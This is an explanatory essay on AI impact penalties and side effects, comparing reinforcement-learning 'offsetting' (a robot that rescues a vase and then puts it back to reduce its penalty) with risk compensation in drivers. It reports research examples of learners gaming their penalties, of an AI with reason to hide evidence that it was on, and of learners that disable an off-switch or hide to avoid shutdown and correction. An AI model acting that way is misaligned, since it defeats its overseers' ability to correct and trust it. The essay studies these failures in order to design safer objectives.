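# Do learners offset limits on their side effects? Impact penalties and the evidence on risk compensation

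## Two meanings of offsetting

In AI safety and in the economics of accidents, offsetting means that a person or computer program responds to a limit or safeguard in a way that cancels part of that measure's purpose.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built a toy world to illustrate a behaviour they call offsetting. A conveyor belt carries a vase, which will break if it reaches the end. A robot earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt, but it also receives a penalty for as long as its surroundings differ from how they would have been had it done nothing. The robot takes the vase off and collects the reward. Had it done nothing, the vase would soon have broken, so the intact vase counts as a difference and the penalty continues. The robot then puts the vase back on the belt, the vase breaks, and the penalty stops.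 Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, a plainer account of the same work, also calls this behaviour overcompensation.

A driver who fastens a seat belt may expect a crash to do less damage and so drive faster, giving up some of the added safety to arrive sooner. Economists call this offsetting too. Sam Peltzman wrote of "offsets" in a 1975 study of American car safety rules, and *Are Drivers of Air-Bag-Equipped Cars More Aggressive?* (Peterson, Hoffer and Millner, 1995) tested what its subtitle calls the "offsetting behavior hypothesis". How much drivers actually do this has long been disputed.

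The two cases look similar on the surface because in each, someone adds a safety measure, the agent adapts, and part of the safety gain disappears. It is less clear whether they are similar enough for us to learn anything about robots from findings about drivers, and we need to define some terms to ask that question precisely.

### Rewards, policies and side effects

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the learner, by trial and error. The learner starts in some state, which is the condition of its surroundings at one moment. It takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Gureckis Lab's *intro to rl*, a teaching page, stresses that this feedback is only one number, with positive values marking relatively good situations and low or negative values working as punishments.

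A policy is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. In an example from 2020 lecture slides at Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college, each step gives a reward of −0.04, and the large rewards of +1 or −1 come only at the end. A learner that looked only one step ahead would find a small loss in every direction, but one that has worked out each state's long-run value will accept a series of these losses to reach the +1. For the same reason, a learner can collect a reward and then spend several more steps destroying the thing that earned it, if doing so increases its total reward.

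These ideas were developed around games and robots, but they are now used more widely. Bista's (2026) textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, has whole chapters on training language models on human feedback and on training models that reason.

A side effect is a change to the surroundings that the task did not require. A robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room has caused a side effect, because it could have gone around the vase. A robot that breaks eggs to make an omelette has not, because the task requires breaking them. Both examples come from Krakovna and colleagues. The damage is permanent in both, so permanence alone does not make a change a side effect.

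A system can cause side effects without malfunctioning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. Because the reward ignores everything except the box, the robot may cause a major disruption for a tiny advantage. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) recounts a real case in Florida, where a robot vacuum cleaner ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the example of an email and calendar agent that moves a meeting, as its user asked, but also notifies people who had nothing to do with it.

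### Why designers do not simply write a list

Amodei and colleagues point out that penalizing the robot for breaking the vase leaves out other disruptions, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls, and that a designer may not be able to identify and penalize every one. The Florida vacuum illustrates the problem, since few engineers would have listed that hazard. Krakovna and colleagues grant that a list of penalties can work for an agent that operates in a narrow set of environments, but they argue that such lists take a lot of human effort and are unlikely to keep up as the environments grow more complex and varied.

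Another argument for a general limit is that side effects are far more alike across tasks than the tasks themselves are. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over the furniture, so a limit that works for one may also work for the other. Amodei and colleagues add that people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to hurt than help.

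An outright ban on irreversible change would be too blunt, because it would forbid even changes people want, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. Designers have therefore looked for ways to penalize change instead. An impact penalty is an amount subtracted from the learner's reward in proportion to how far the world has moved from a baseline state chosen for comparison. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes in a short review of this literature that the baseline is often a scenario in which the learner takes no action. A harm budget is a ceiling on the total measured harm a learner may cause, and harm below the ceiling carries no penalty.

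A general limit on impact shortens the list of side effects a designer must specify but does not eliminate it. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Victoria Krakovna defended low impact as a modest substitute for teaching a machine all of human values. She argued that the agent might not do exactly what people want, but it would at least avoid catastrophes. She also conceded that no useful measure of impact can ignore values altogether. She gave an example from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The spill matters only if the water was special in some way, and the robot cannot tell whether it was without knowing something about what people care about.

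Companies that build language-model agents now set limits of this general kind in written instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, tells the assistant to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. Its examples include sending emails and deleting files. If a user wants an inbox cleared, the assistant should offer to archive old promotional mail, which the user can recover, before it deletes anything. Such an instruction sets no explicit penalty per unit of change, which is one reason to be careful about applying findings from robots with impact penalties to language models.

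### Undoing, risk compensation and displacement

An agent can offset a limit or a safeguard in at least three ways, and the word "offsetting" alone doesn't make clear which one a writer means.

Undoing means that the agent reverses or counterbalances its own earlier effects, so that its measured impact falls. In the standard example, a robot saves a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back. But undoing can also be what people want, as Krakovna came to stress after the 2018 work. Her example in the interview is a robot that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, wind may knock things over or burglars may get in, so the household wants the robot to reverse its own action and close the door. Opening the door was only a means to the shopping, whereas saving the vase was the task itself. A limit that discouraged every kind of undoing would discourage the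 robot from closing the door as well as from putting the vase back.

Risk compensation means that a protected person or agent takes more risk because the protection makes risk-taking less harmful to them. An example would be a driver who goes faster because they are wearing a seat belt. James Hedlund, who surveyed the theory in a lecture to injury-prevention specialists in 2000, described it as the idea that people "use up" the added safety through riskier actions. Some of the extra risk can fall on third parties, meaning people outside the protected group. A seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so if belted drivers go faster, pedestrians are in more danger.

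Displacement means that an agent responds to a limit on one measured harm by causing harm in a way that nobody measures. Amodei and colleagues describe a version in which designers worry about what a robot *could* do, so they penalise it for holding power over its surroundings. While a vase is intact, the robot is penalised for being able to break it. Smashing the vase removes that option and lowers the penalty, even though it causes the damage the designers were worried about.

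There is a loose parallel in people. According to risk homeostasis theory, they hold a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they are back at it. Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, list three ways people can do this under the theory: behaving differently within the same activity, switching to another mode, or avoiding the risk altogether. Someone who takes up motorcycling because motorcycles have become safer has switched modes. A researcher who looked only at how existing motorcyclists ride would miss this change, even though the new rider is not trying to evade measurement.

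### The offset fraction

To compare cases as different as these, it helps to have one number for how much of the intended gain went missing. The offset fraction is

offset fraction = 1 − (realised benefit ÷ expected benefit)

where the expected benefit is what the safeguard would deliver if everyone went on behaving as before. The idea comes from road safety. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, relates the actual change in safety to the change that engineers expect through a feedback parameter, and the offset fraction is that parameter with its sign reversed.

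Suppose 200 people a year die on a region's roads, and engineers calculate that a new kind of guard rail would save 40 of them if nobody drove differently. After the rails go up, annual deaths fall to 170. The rails have saved 30 lives instead of 40, so the offset fraction is 1 − 30/40, or 0.25. We would interpret other outcomes as follows:

| Deaths after the change | Lives saved (40 expected) | Offset fraction | Reading |
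|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | −0.25 | People became more careful |
| 160 | 40 | 0 | No offsetting |
| 170 | 30 | 0.25 | Partial offsetting |
| 200 | 0 | 1 | Complete offsetting |
| 210 | −10 | 1.25 | The safeguard backfired |

Much of the dispute over risk compensation is about where real safeguards fall in this table. Evans thinks people almost certainly change their behavior in some way in response to something as conspicuous as a seat belt, but calls this a truism of no practical importance because what matters is the size of the response. Evans quotes a related point that the traffic researcher Smeed made in 1949. Smeed expected that better roads would nearly always tempt motorists to drive faster, but saw no reason why the extra speed should exactly cancel the benefit.

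The fraction depends on a forecast. If the engineers were too optimistic and the guard rails could only ever have saved 30 people, then the 0.25 in the example comes from their error and not from any change in how people drove. The fraction also measures a loss without explaining it. Evans objects to the term "risk compensation" for this reason, because it names an observation after a mechanism that might explain it.

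For a learner, the offset fraction can be undefined on a single task. In the vase world, a robot with no impact penalty would rescue the vase and leave it alone, so the penalty has no damage to prevent and its expected benefit is zero. The fraction therefore has to be calculated across many tasks. Suppose an unpenalised robot breaks 20 objects in a hundred assorted runs, and the designers expect a penalty to prevent all 20 breakages. The penalised robot breaks none of those objects, but it puts 5 rescued vases back on their belts, and they break. The penalty saves a net 15 objects instead of 20, so the offset fraction is again 0.25.

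### Which way the price moves

Economists expect an agent to do less of something when it has to give up more to do it, and more when it has to give up less. An impact penalty and a seat belt change this tradeoff in opposite directions. The penalty reduces the learner's reward for each unit of measured difference from the baseline, so the learner causes less of the measured effect. The seat belt reduces the injury a driver can expect from each bit of extra speed, so the driver takes more risk.

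The harm has a different cause in each case. The robot shrinks the measured difference, as its designers told it to, but the measure counts a saved vase as a difference and a broken one as none. A better measure might fix that, but it would not slow the driver, who understands the seat belt correctly and prefers to use part of its protection to drive faster.

Evidence about one kind of offsetting is not automatically evidence about the other. Proof that belted drivers do not speed up would show how drivers respond when crashes become less harmful, but a robot penalised for every moment the vase stays intact would still have reason to put it back. Drivers also have to notice a safeguard before they can respond to it, and Evans points out that most people have no idea that their car doors contain protective beams. An impact penalty is part of the reward used in training, so the learner does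 not have to notice it.

The difference between undoing and risk compensation is not a difference between machines and people. If engineers give a walking robot a harness that catches it when it falls, it loses less reward by falling, and training may favour a faster and clumsier gait. That would be risk compensation in a learner, and studies of belted drivers might be relevant to it. A harm budget is a mixed case. Compared with a penalty on every unit of harm, it penalises harm less up to the ceiling and much more beyond it. Displacement belongs with the cases where a penalty is raised, since penalising one route makes every unpenalised route more attractive by comparison.

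The question to answer, then, is under what conditions one should expect undoing, risk compensation or displacement from a learner.

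## Why an impact penalty can pay a learner to undo its own work

Undoing is the easiest of the three to predict, because it follows from how the penalty is calculated. A learner that puts a rescued vase back on its belt has usually found the behaviour that earns the most under the reward its designers wrote. Fairly small changes to that reward can create or remove the incentive to undo.

### The penalised reward

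Krakovna and colleagues give the learner, at every step, a total reward of

r(s, a) − β × d(current state; baseline)

The term r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, for example the reward for lifting a vase off a belt. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between the current state and the baseline as a number, which is zero if the two match in every respect that d measures. The weight β is the penalty for each unit of difference, in units of task reward.

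The weight also lets the learner distinguish side effects from changes that the task needs, without anyone having to list which changes are acceptable. Suppose the penalty β × d is 5 for breaking a vase and 5 for breaking a few eggs. A robot that would gain 1 by taking the short path through the vase would lose 4 overall, so it walks round. A robot that earns 50 for making an omelette still breaks the eggs.

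An older proposal has the same structure. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) were worried about a very powerful AI with a simple goal, such as one that filters spam by shutting down the internet. They give it the objective U = u − μR, where u is the goal, R is a penalty for impact and μ is the penalty's weight. They cap u but not R, so that an enormous success cannot offset an enormous impact. They measure impact against a world in which the AI was never turned on. To give that world a real probability, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares its forecast of the world if the signal arrived with its forecast if the signal was blocked.

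Every action rearranges atoms, so a comparison in full physical detail would count every action as a huge impact. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest comparing millions or billions of coarse quantities instead, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They also consider a version of R based on detectability, in which the penalty depends on how much evidence an observer would need to work out that the AI had ever been on. An AI with that penalty would have a fairly direct reason to hide evidence that it had been on.

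### Three baselines

The simplest choice is the starting-state baseline, which compares the world with how it was when the learner began. This works well if only the learner changes the world. Otherwise, the penalty also covers changes the learner did not cause. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a clock's moving hands. Krakovna and colleagues use a restaurant where a belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so a robot that only has to cross the room can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. They call this behaviour interference.

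The inaction baseline removes that motive by comparing the world with the state it would be in if the learner had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot is not penalized for it. Armstrong and Levinstein use a version of this baseline in which the learner is never switched on, though later researchers usually mean a learner that is present and keeps choosing a "do nothing" action.

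Its weakness, as the vase on the belt shows, is that it penalises success when the task is to prevent something. One commenter on *overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, an online post about penalties of this kind, gave the example of a machine that deflects an asteroid that would have killed everyone. The future then contains human activity that the baseline lacks, so the penalty gives the machine a reason to offset what it did.

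Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to deal with this. With this baseline, the penalty compares the actual world with how it would be if the learner had replaced only its last action with doing nothing. The learner's earlier actions are the same in both cases, so their effects cancel out.

### The vase in numbers

This example takes its reward and episode length from the vase world of Krakovna and colleagues, and the other figures are illustrative. The robot earns 50 for taking the vase off the belt. The episode lasts 20 steps, numbered 0 to 19, and the robot rescues the vase at step 2. The penalty, β × d, is 2 on every step that ends with the vase off the belt. Moving itself carries no penalty.

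Take the inaction baseline first. If the robot rescues the vase and then stays put, it pays the penalty on 18 steps, from step 2 to step 19:

50 − (18 × 2) = 14

If it puts the vase back three steps after the rescue, at step 5, it pays on steps 2, 3 and 4 only:

50 − (3 × 2) = 44

The robot earns 30 more reward by destroying what it was rewarded for saving. It has already received the 50, and nothing in the task reward would deduct it afterward.

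Changing the penalty's weight does not remove the incentive to put the vase back. The gain from doing so is 15 steps' worth of penalty, which is above zero for any penalty at all. Cutting the penalty to 0.2 a step still leaves a gain of 3. Raising it makes matters worse. At 3 a step, a robot that rescues the vase and keeps it safe ends on −4, which is less than the zero it would get by never touching the vase, while a robot that rescues the vase and then returns it ends on 41.

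Armstrong and Levinstein had already warned about adjusting the weight, for a different reason. A cautious designer would start with a huge μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. They point out that the designer might take a million small steps through the "do nothing" range and then, with the next one, jump over the safe range, if there is one, into dangerous behaviour.

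With the stepwise baseline, the robot pays for the rescue once. At step 2 the comparison is between a vase off the belt and a vase still on it, which costs 2. At step 3 the robot stays put, and doing nothing would have left the vase in the same place, so the difference is zero. It stays zero until the end:

50 − 2 = 48

The robot no longer has a reason to put the vase back, whatever the value of β, because it has no further penalties to avoid. Doing so would add a penalty, since the vase would be on the belt, whereas it would have stayed safe if the robot had done nothing at step 5. If that penalty is also 2, the robot ends with 46.

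### Catching delayed damage

The stepwise baseline has a loophole. Suppose a robot takes a vase from a shelf and sets it on a moving belt. The vase is still intact, so the robot is penalized only for moving it. Some steps later the vase falls off the end and breaks. The penalty doesn't count the breakage, because by then the vase would have broken even if the robot had done nothing in place of its last action.

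Researchers close this loophole with inaction rollouts, which simulate what happens if the learner does nothing from a given state onward. They run one rollout from the state that the action produced and another from the state that doing nothing would have produced, and compare the two. The vase breaks in the first and stays on its shelf in the second, so the robot is penalized for the breakage when it sets the vase on the belt.

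Turner and colleagues show how much a one-step comparison can understate an impact. Suppose people will switch off a learner unless it disables the off-switch within two steps, and the penalty tracks only its ability to stay on. Staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), where γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number just below 1 by which the learner multiplies value for each step into the future. The learner gets that full value if it disables the switch immediately. If it does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so it loses almost nothing and the measured difference is 1. With rollouts, the comparison is with continuing to do nothing, which ends in shutdown, so the difference is the full 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 that they use in their experiments.

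Turner and colleagues use rollouts to compare the two futures at a single later step, which is simple but misses anything that happens afterward. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at all later steps and give distant steps less weight. Both methods need a model that predicts what happens when the learner does nothing, which is easy to supply in a toy world but much harder outside one.

Rollouts also assume that the learner stops acting immediately. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a robot that jumps cannot plan its landing in the simulation. They would like future rollouts to be closer to what the learner will actually do.

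### What counts as a difference

The vase calculation assumed that the deviation measure counts a rescued vase as different from a broken one, but not every measure does.

A simple measure asks how hard it would be to get from the current state back to the baseline state. It has a serious fault, which is that it reaches its maximum as soon as return becomes impossible. A robot that has broken one vase has nothing to lose by breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to fix this. They first define the reachability of state y from state x as

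R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy achieves

where N is the number of steps the learner takes to get from x to y. If it is already there, N is zero and reachability is 1. If it can never get there, reachability is 0. In between, more distant states score lower, unless the designers set γ to 1, in which case the only question is whether the learner can get there at all. Writing s for the current state and b for the baseline, relative reachability is

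d(s; b) = (1 / number of states) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

with the sum running over every state x. In words, it is the average amount of reachability that the learner has lost compared with the baseline. Gains count as zero.

A small example shows why this measure responds to the amount of damage. A room has two vases, each either intact or broken, which makes four possible states. The learner can break vases but not mend them, so it can reach all four states while both vases are intact. After it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach two of the four, so with γ at 1 the measure is 0.5. After it breaks both, it can no longer reach three, and the measure rises to 0.75. The simpler measure would give 1 in both cases.

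Attainable utility, which Turner and colleagues developed from this idea, replaces states with goals. The designers pick a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random and need have nothing to do with the task. For each one, V_i(s) is the most the learner could earn from state s if it pursued that goal alone. The measure is

d(s; b) = (1 / number of goals) × Σ |V_i(b) − V_i(s)|

or the average change in what the learner could achieve. In their own version, Turner and colleagues build in the stepwise baseline by comparing the value of taking an action with the value of doing nothing. They then divide the result by the learner's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, so that the penalty does not depend on the units in which those goals pay.

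Because of the vertical bars, that formula penalizes gains in ability as much as losses. A robot that has rescued a vase can pursue goals involving vases that it could not pursue if the vase had broken, so the rescue counts as a change, and under an inaction baseline the robot has a reason to reverse it. Under relative reachability with γ at 1, the robot has no such reason. It can still break the vase later, so it has lost no option and the penalty is zero. If γ is slightly below 1, the robot again has a reason to break the vase, because the state with a broken vase is now a few steps away when it could have been the present state, and the formula counts that delay as a small loss.

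If designers count only permanent losses and keep the inaction baseline, the learner can make any reversible mess without penalty. Turner and colleagues give another reason for counting gains. Suppose a factory robot foresees that people are about to switch it off to correct its goals, and it hides. Compared with being off, it has gained abilities and lost none, so a measure of losses alone would not discourage it from hiding.

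Neither formula accounts for which changes people mind. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The AI may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen. This is displacement, in the terms used here, and a better baseline would not prevent it.

### The open door

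By 2019 the stepwise baseline with rollouts seemed to stop learners from undoing their own work. The main argument against it came from some of the people who had recommended it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes the case of the shopping robot and the open door as a series of states, with a vase inside the house and wind outside.

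The robot starts in the house with the door shut and must open the door to leave. It is then outside, with the door open and the vase still intact. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks the vase over and breaks it, and the robot goes on to the store. If it closes the door before going to the store, the vase stays intact.

Under the stepwise baseline, the robot receives a penalty for the vase when it opens the door, because the rollout from opening the door contains a broken vase and the rollout from doing nothing does not. It cannot avoid this penalty, since it has no other way to get to the store. Once it is outside, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the broken vase becomes part of the baseline. The robot can then walk away without further penalty. Closing the door would use up a step and would not cancel the earlier penalty. Under a measure that counts gains as well as losses,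 the robot would even receive a second penalty for saving the vase.

The inaction baseline handles this case correctly. If the robot had done nothing since the start, the door would have stayed shut and the vase would have stayed whole. A broken vase differs from that baseline, so the robot keeps incurring a penalty for it, which it can avoid by closing the door.

The sushi, vase and door examples together show how each baseline fails. The table assumes a deviation measure that detects the relevant change in each case.

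| Baseline | Sushi on its way to a customer | Vase rescued from a belt | Door opened to go shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Robot takes the food away | Robot keeps the vase safe | Robot closes the door |
| Inaction | Robot leaves the food alone | Robot puts the vase back | Robot closes the door |
| Stepwise inaction | Robot leaves the food alone | Robot keeps the vase safe | Robot leaves the door open |

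Each baseline fails in one column. The stepwise baseline prevents the robot from putting the vase back only because it removes the reward for all undoing, including closing a door.

The baseline has a further weakness in any task where stopping is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in their earlier paper that if a learner is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The penalty therefore compares the learner's actions with an outcome in which the car is already wrecked. Spilled coffee makes no difference to a wrecked car, so the learner could spill it without penalty.

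### Wanted and unwanted undoing

Krakovna and colleagues trace the difference between the vase and the door to whether the effect was part of the task's objective. Lindner and colleagues generalize this, saying that undoing is unwanted when it reverses a consequence of completing the task, and wanted when it reverses a state that was only a step toward completing it. They also explain why a designer is likely to end up with the unwanted kind. A designer usually rewards a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase being off the belt, but people want the task done for its consequences, such as the vase being whole tomorrow. In all but very simple tasks, nobody can attach a reward to every such consequence, so most earn no reward. The impact penalty then gives them a negative value because they differ from the baseline.

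This explanation suggests that the task reward is partly at fault, and Krakovna and colleagues proposed changing it. They would keep the inaction baseline, which allows all undoing, but reward the robot in every state where the task is complete, such as those where the vase is off the belt, rather than only once at the moment of rescue. They concede that a designer cannot list everything a learner should *not* do, but think it reasonable to expect a description of what it *should* do, and keeping the vase safe belongs in that description.

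In the earlier illustration, this would mean replacing the reward of 50 with a reward of 3 for each step the vase is off the belt, while keeping the penalty at 2. Leaving the vase off the belt would then earn the robot a net 1 point a step, or 18 points over 18 steps, while putting it back after three steps would earn only 3. The robot would therefore keep the vase safe, and in the house with the open door it would still have its reason to close the door. But the reward has to exceed the penalty. With a reward of 1.5 a step, the robot would lose half a point for each step it kept the vase safe, so it would do best never to rescue it.

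Lindner and colleagues have three objections. One is that the states after a task is complete can themselves contain harm. A reward for those states that is large enough to stop the learner undoing its work may also be large enough to make it pursue them regardless of the damage that comes with them. In the illustration, if a designer raises the reward from 3 to 30 to be safe, the robot would also cause far more damage to get the vase off the belt a step sooner.

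They also object that many tasks have no finished state. A learner that keeps a warehouse in order or controls a power station receives its reward bit by bit, and there is no point at which the designer could start rewarding it for having finished. This objection limits where the proposal applies but doesn't count against it for tasks like the one with the vase.

Their last objection is about shutdown. If a learner collects its whole reward at the moment of rescue, it loses nothing by being turned off afterward. But if it earns 1 for each step the vase stays safe, it loses 1 for every step it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off. This seems the most serious of the three objections, because the motive comes from the same feature that makes the proposal work. How much it matters depends on whether the learner can resist shutdown, which a robot in a toy world with a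 conveyor belt cannot do.

### Should a penalty forbid undoing at all?

Researchers have also debated offsetting online. One of them, defending attainable utility, listed "no offsetting" among the requirements for any impact measure. Under this requirement, a measure should never give a learner a reason to lower its measured impact by making the world more like it was, or more like it would have been. A critic replied that this makes the order of work matter far too much. For example, a stepwise penalty treats an AI that builds a nuclear reactor and then adds the safety features very differently from one that builds the safety features first and then the dangerous parts, even though both end up with the same plant.

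The penalties work as the critic claimed. If the AI builds the reactor first, a rollout from that point includes a radiation leak, and the AI is penalized for it. The leak is then part of the default outcome, so the AI has no further reason to prevent it. If the AI builds the safety features first, no rollout ever contains a leak.

The defender considered this a strength because people may switch an AI off at any time, so its plans ought to be harmless at every stage, not just at the end. An AI penalized heavily for building an unprotected reactor will build the protection first. If the AI makes a mistake, people can turn it off and repair the damage themselves. The defender also asked how a measure that permits undoing could specify what to undo without relying on judgments about what people value, which impact measures were supposed to avoid.

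The critic answered that some safe plans become dangerous if stopped partway. A driver on a motorway who suddenly stops doing anything will crash, yet competent driving is not a drastic intervention. An AI may also learn that an action was dangerous only after taking it, when it is too late to choose a better order. The defender accepted the driving example but suggested that the AI could instead build a self-driving car that needs only a single action to start. The critic noted that people would find such a successor harder to interrupt than the original AI.

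The critic and the defender did not settle the argument, and the critic ended it more doubtful that any sensible impact measure exists. On the narrower question of which step comes first, the door example seems to favour the critic. The defender is right about tasks where the learner can put the safeguard in place first, and the reactor is probably one of them. But people can close a door behind them only after walking through it. When the risky step must come first, a stepwise penalty leaves the learner with no reason to clean up.

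The defender also pointed out that a learner could arrange the undoing in advance, a difficulty that affects every method in this section. It might build a device that responds to one button press by taking the vase off the belt and then putting it back. The robot would press the button once, collect its reward and never have to decide to undo anything. A stepwise baseline with rollouts compares the results of pressing the button with those of not pressing it, and the vase ends up broken either way. The defender was unsure how to forbid such plans without also forbidding ordinary ones, such as building a car to take someone to work.

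### Baselines proposed since

No baseline proposed since then separates wanted from unwanted undoing for tasks in general. Some do so for tasks with a clear finish, and others are compromises.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, suggest a compromise based on time. The learner would plan a short stretch of actions all at once, and the designers would compare the result with doing nothing for the same period. Within the stretch the learner has a reason to clean up after itself, so a robot on its way to buy groceries closes the door. It has no reason to reverse things it did long ago. Naiff and Goel consider those late reversals more dangerous, because other people may by then have made decisions that depend on the change. They accept that some unwanted undoing would remain within the stretch, but think it may not be too bad. The household in the illustration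 would still lose its vase, because the robot puts it back after three steps, which would fall within almost any useful stretch. Harm that appears only after the stretch ends would also escape the penalty.

Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, changed how the penalty adds up over time. They proved that the total size of their penalty depends only on the learner's final impact. As Naiff and Goel describe the method, the learner pays at each step for the increase in its distance from the baseline and gets a refund for any decrease, roughly

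γ × d(next state; baseline) − d(current state; baseline)

When we add up these amounts over an episode, with the usual discounting, each intermediate distance cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the final distance remains, provided that the learner started at the baseline. If a robot opens a door and then closes it, closing the door cancels the penalty for opening it.

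With an inaction baseline and no discounting, this method would reduce the robot's incentive to put the vase back but not remove it. A robot that rescues the vase and then leaves it alone loses 2 points once and ends with 48. A robot that puts it back regains the 2 points and ends with 50. The gain from undoing the rescue falls from 30 points to 2 and no longer grows with the length of the episode. Even a small deduction for moving the vase could cancel it. But the robot regains points for returning the vase by the same rule that lets it regain them for closing the door.

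Another idea, from online discussion of the door example, does separate the two cases. It uses the inaction baseline but restarts it whenever the learner receives a task reward. When the robot takes the vase off the belt and receives its reward of 50, the baseline becomes what would happen if the robot did nothing from then on. The vase would stay safe, so the robot incurs a penalty for putting it back on the belt but not for leaving it off. The robot on its way to the store has received no reward yet, so its baseline still begins in the house with the door shut, and it can reduce its penalty by closing the door.

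This relies on the reward arriving only when part of the task is complete. Designers often add small rewards along the way to speed up learning, and each of those would restart the baseline and remove the penalty for anything the learner had not yet cleaned up. If the learner earned a reward on every step, the baseline would restart on every step, making it the same as the stepwise baseline.

Lindner and colleagues draw the distinction using cause and effect. Suppose the designers have a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each event to the events it causes, and mark the goal on it. Everything downstream of the goal is a consequence of the task, and the baseline should give the learner no reason to disturb it. The learner may undo anything else. The vase survives because it is off the belt, so the robot must leave it alone. The robot may close the door, though, because the open door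 is upstream of reaching the store.

In theory, this makes the distinction correctly, but it needs a correct causal graph of the learner's surroundings and a goal that someone can mark on that graph. Lindner and colleagues offer it as a direction for research, not a working method, and say the problem remains open for tasks that give reward gradually.

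## Gridworld experiments on undoing

By the arithmetic of the vase, a perfect optimizer would put the vase back, but a program learning by trial and error might never discover that doing so raises its score. In 2018 and 2019, two groups of researchers used very small simulated worlds to test whether such programs would discover it.

### Why researchers use gridworlds

A gridworld is a flat grid of cells in which the learner occupies one cell and moves up, down, left or right. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) published a set of gridworlds no larger than ten cells by ten. They chose such simple worlds because the learning problem is easy and because few other factors can confuse the explanation of what a learner does, such as putting a vase back on a belt.

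Leike and colleagues gave each world two scores, a reward that the learner sees during training and a performance score that it never sees. The performance score records what the designers wanted, including the absence of side effects. They described their worlds as minimal safety checks, since an algorithm that misbehaves in a tiny grid is unlikely to behave well somewhere more complicated. Passing such a check is much weaker evidence of how an algorithm will behave in more complicated settings.

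They also predicted undoing before anyone had demonstrated it. They warned that a learner whose penalty compares the world with how it would be if the learner had done nothing might "overcompensate" by restoring the default outcome after achieving its goal.

### The vase, sushi and box worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested that prediction the following year and revised the work in 2019. Their learner used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the total reward that will follow from taking each action in each state, and updates the estimates with experience. Training lasted 10,000 episodes. The learner moved at random at first, the share of random moves fell steadily to zero over the first 9,000 episodes, and for the last 1,000 it always took the action with the highest estimate. They averaged their results over 20 runs with different random seeds.

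They paired each of the three baselines with eight versions of the deviation measure, which makes 24 penalties. The measures were relative reachability, attainable utility, and unreachability, a simple measure of how hard it is to get back to the baseline. The versions differed in whether they discounted distant states, with a factor of 0.99, and whether they counted gains as well as losses.

For each penalty in each world, they tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best performance score. This favored the penalties, because a designer outside a toy world has no such score to tune against. It also makes the failures more convincing, since a penalty that scored 0 did no better at any other weight.

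On their scale, 1 is the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 is the behaviour they feared. In the vase world, a learner with no penalty scored 0.98. All eight penalties with the starting-state baseline did well, and so did all eight with the stepwise baseline. The results for the inaction baseline were as follows:

| Deviation measure, with the inaction baseline | Discounted | Undiscounted |
|---|---|---|
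| Unreachability | Puts the vase back | Keeps it safe |
| Relative reachability, losses only | Puts the vase back | Keeps it safe |
| Relative reachability, gains and losses | Puts the vase back | Puts the vase back |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Mixed | Not tested |
| Attainable utility, gains and losses | Puts the vase back | Not tested |

The discounted unreachability and relative reachability penalties scored 0, meaning the robot rescued the vase, collected its 50 points and put the vase back on the belt.

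The two undiscounted penalties avoided this because a reversible rescue costs nothing under them, which leaves the robot no penalty to escape.

Krakovna and colleagues had expected that penalty to cause undoing, and they think it sometimes failed to do so because the learner's estimates had not settled. If they are right, the mixed result is less reassuring, because a better learner would have put the vase back in the runs where this one left it alone.

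The other worlds tested for different faults, and both exceptions failed in one of them. In the box world, a robot gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each move, and a box blocks its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the right, where the robot can still push it back, though doing so leaves the robot on the other side of the box. Neither route lets the robot restore the exact starting arrangement, so unreachability gives both the maximum penalty and the robot takes the shorter one. Unreachability scored 0 with every baseline, while relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1.

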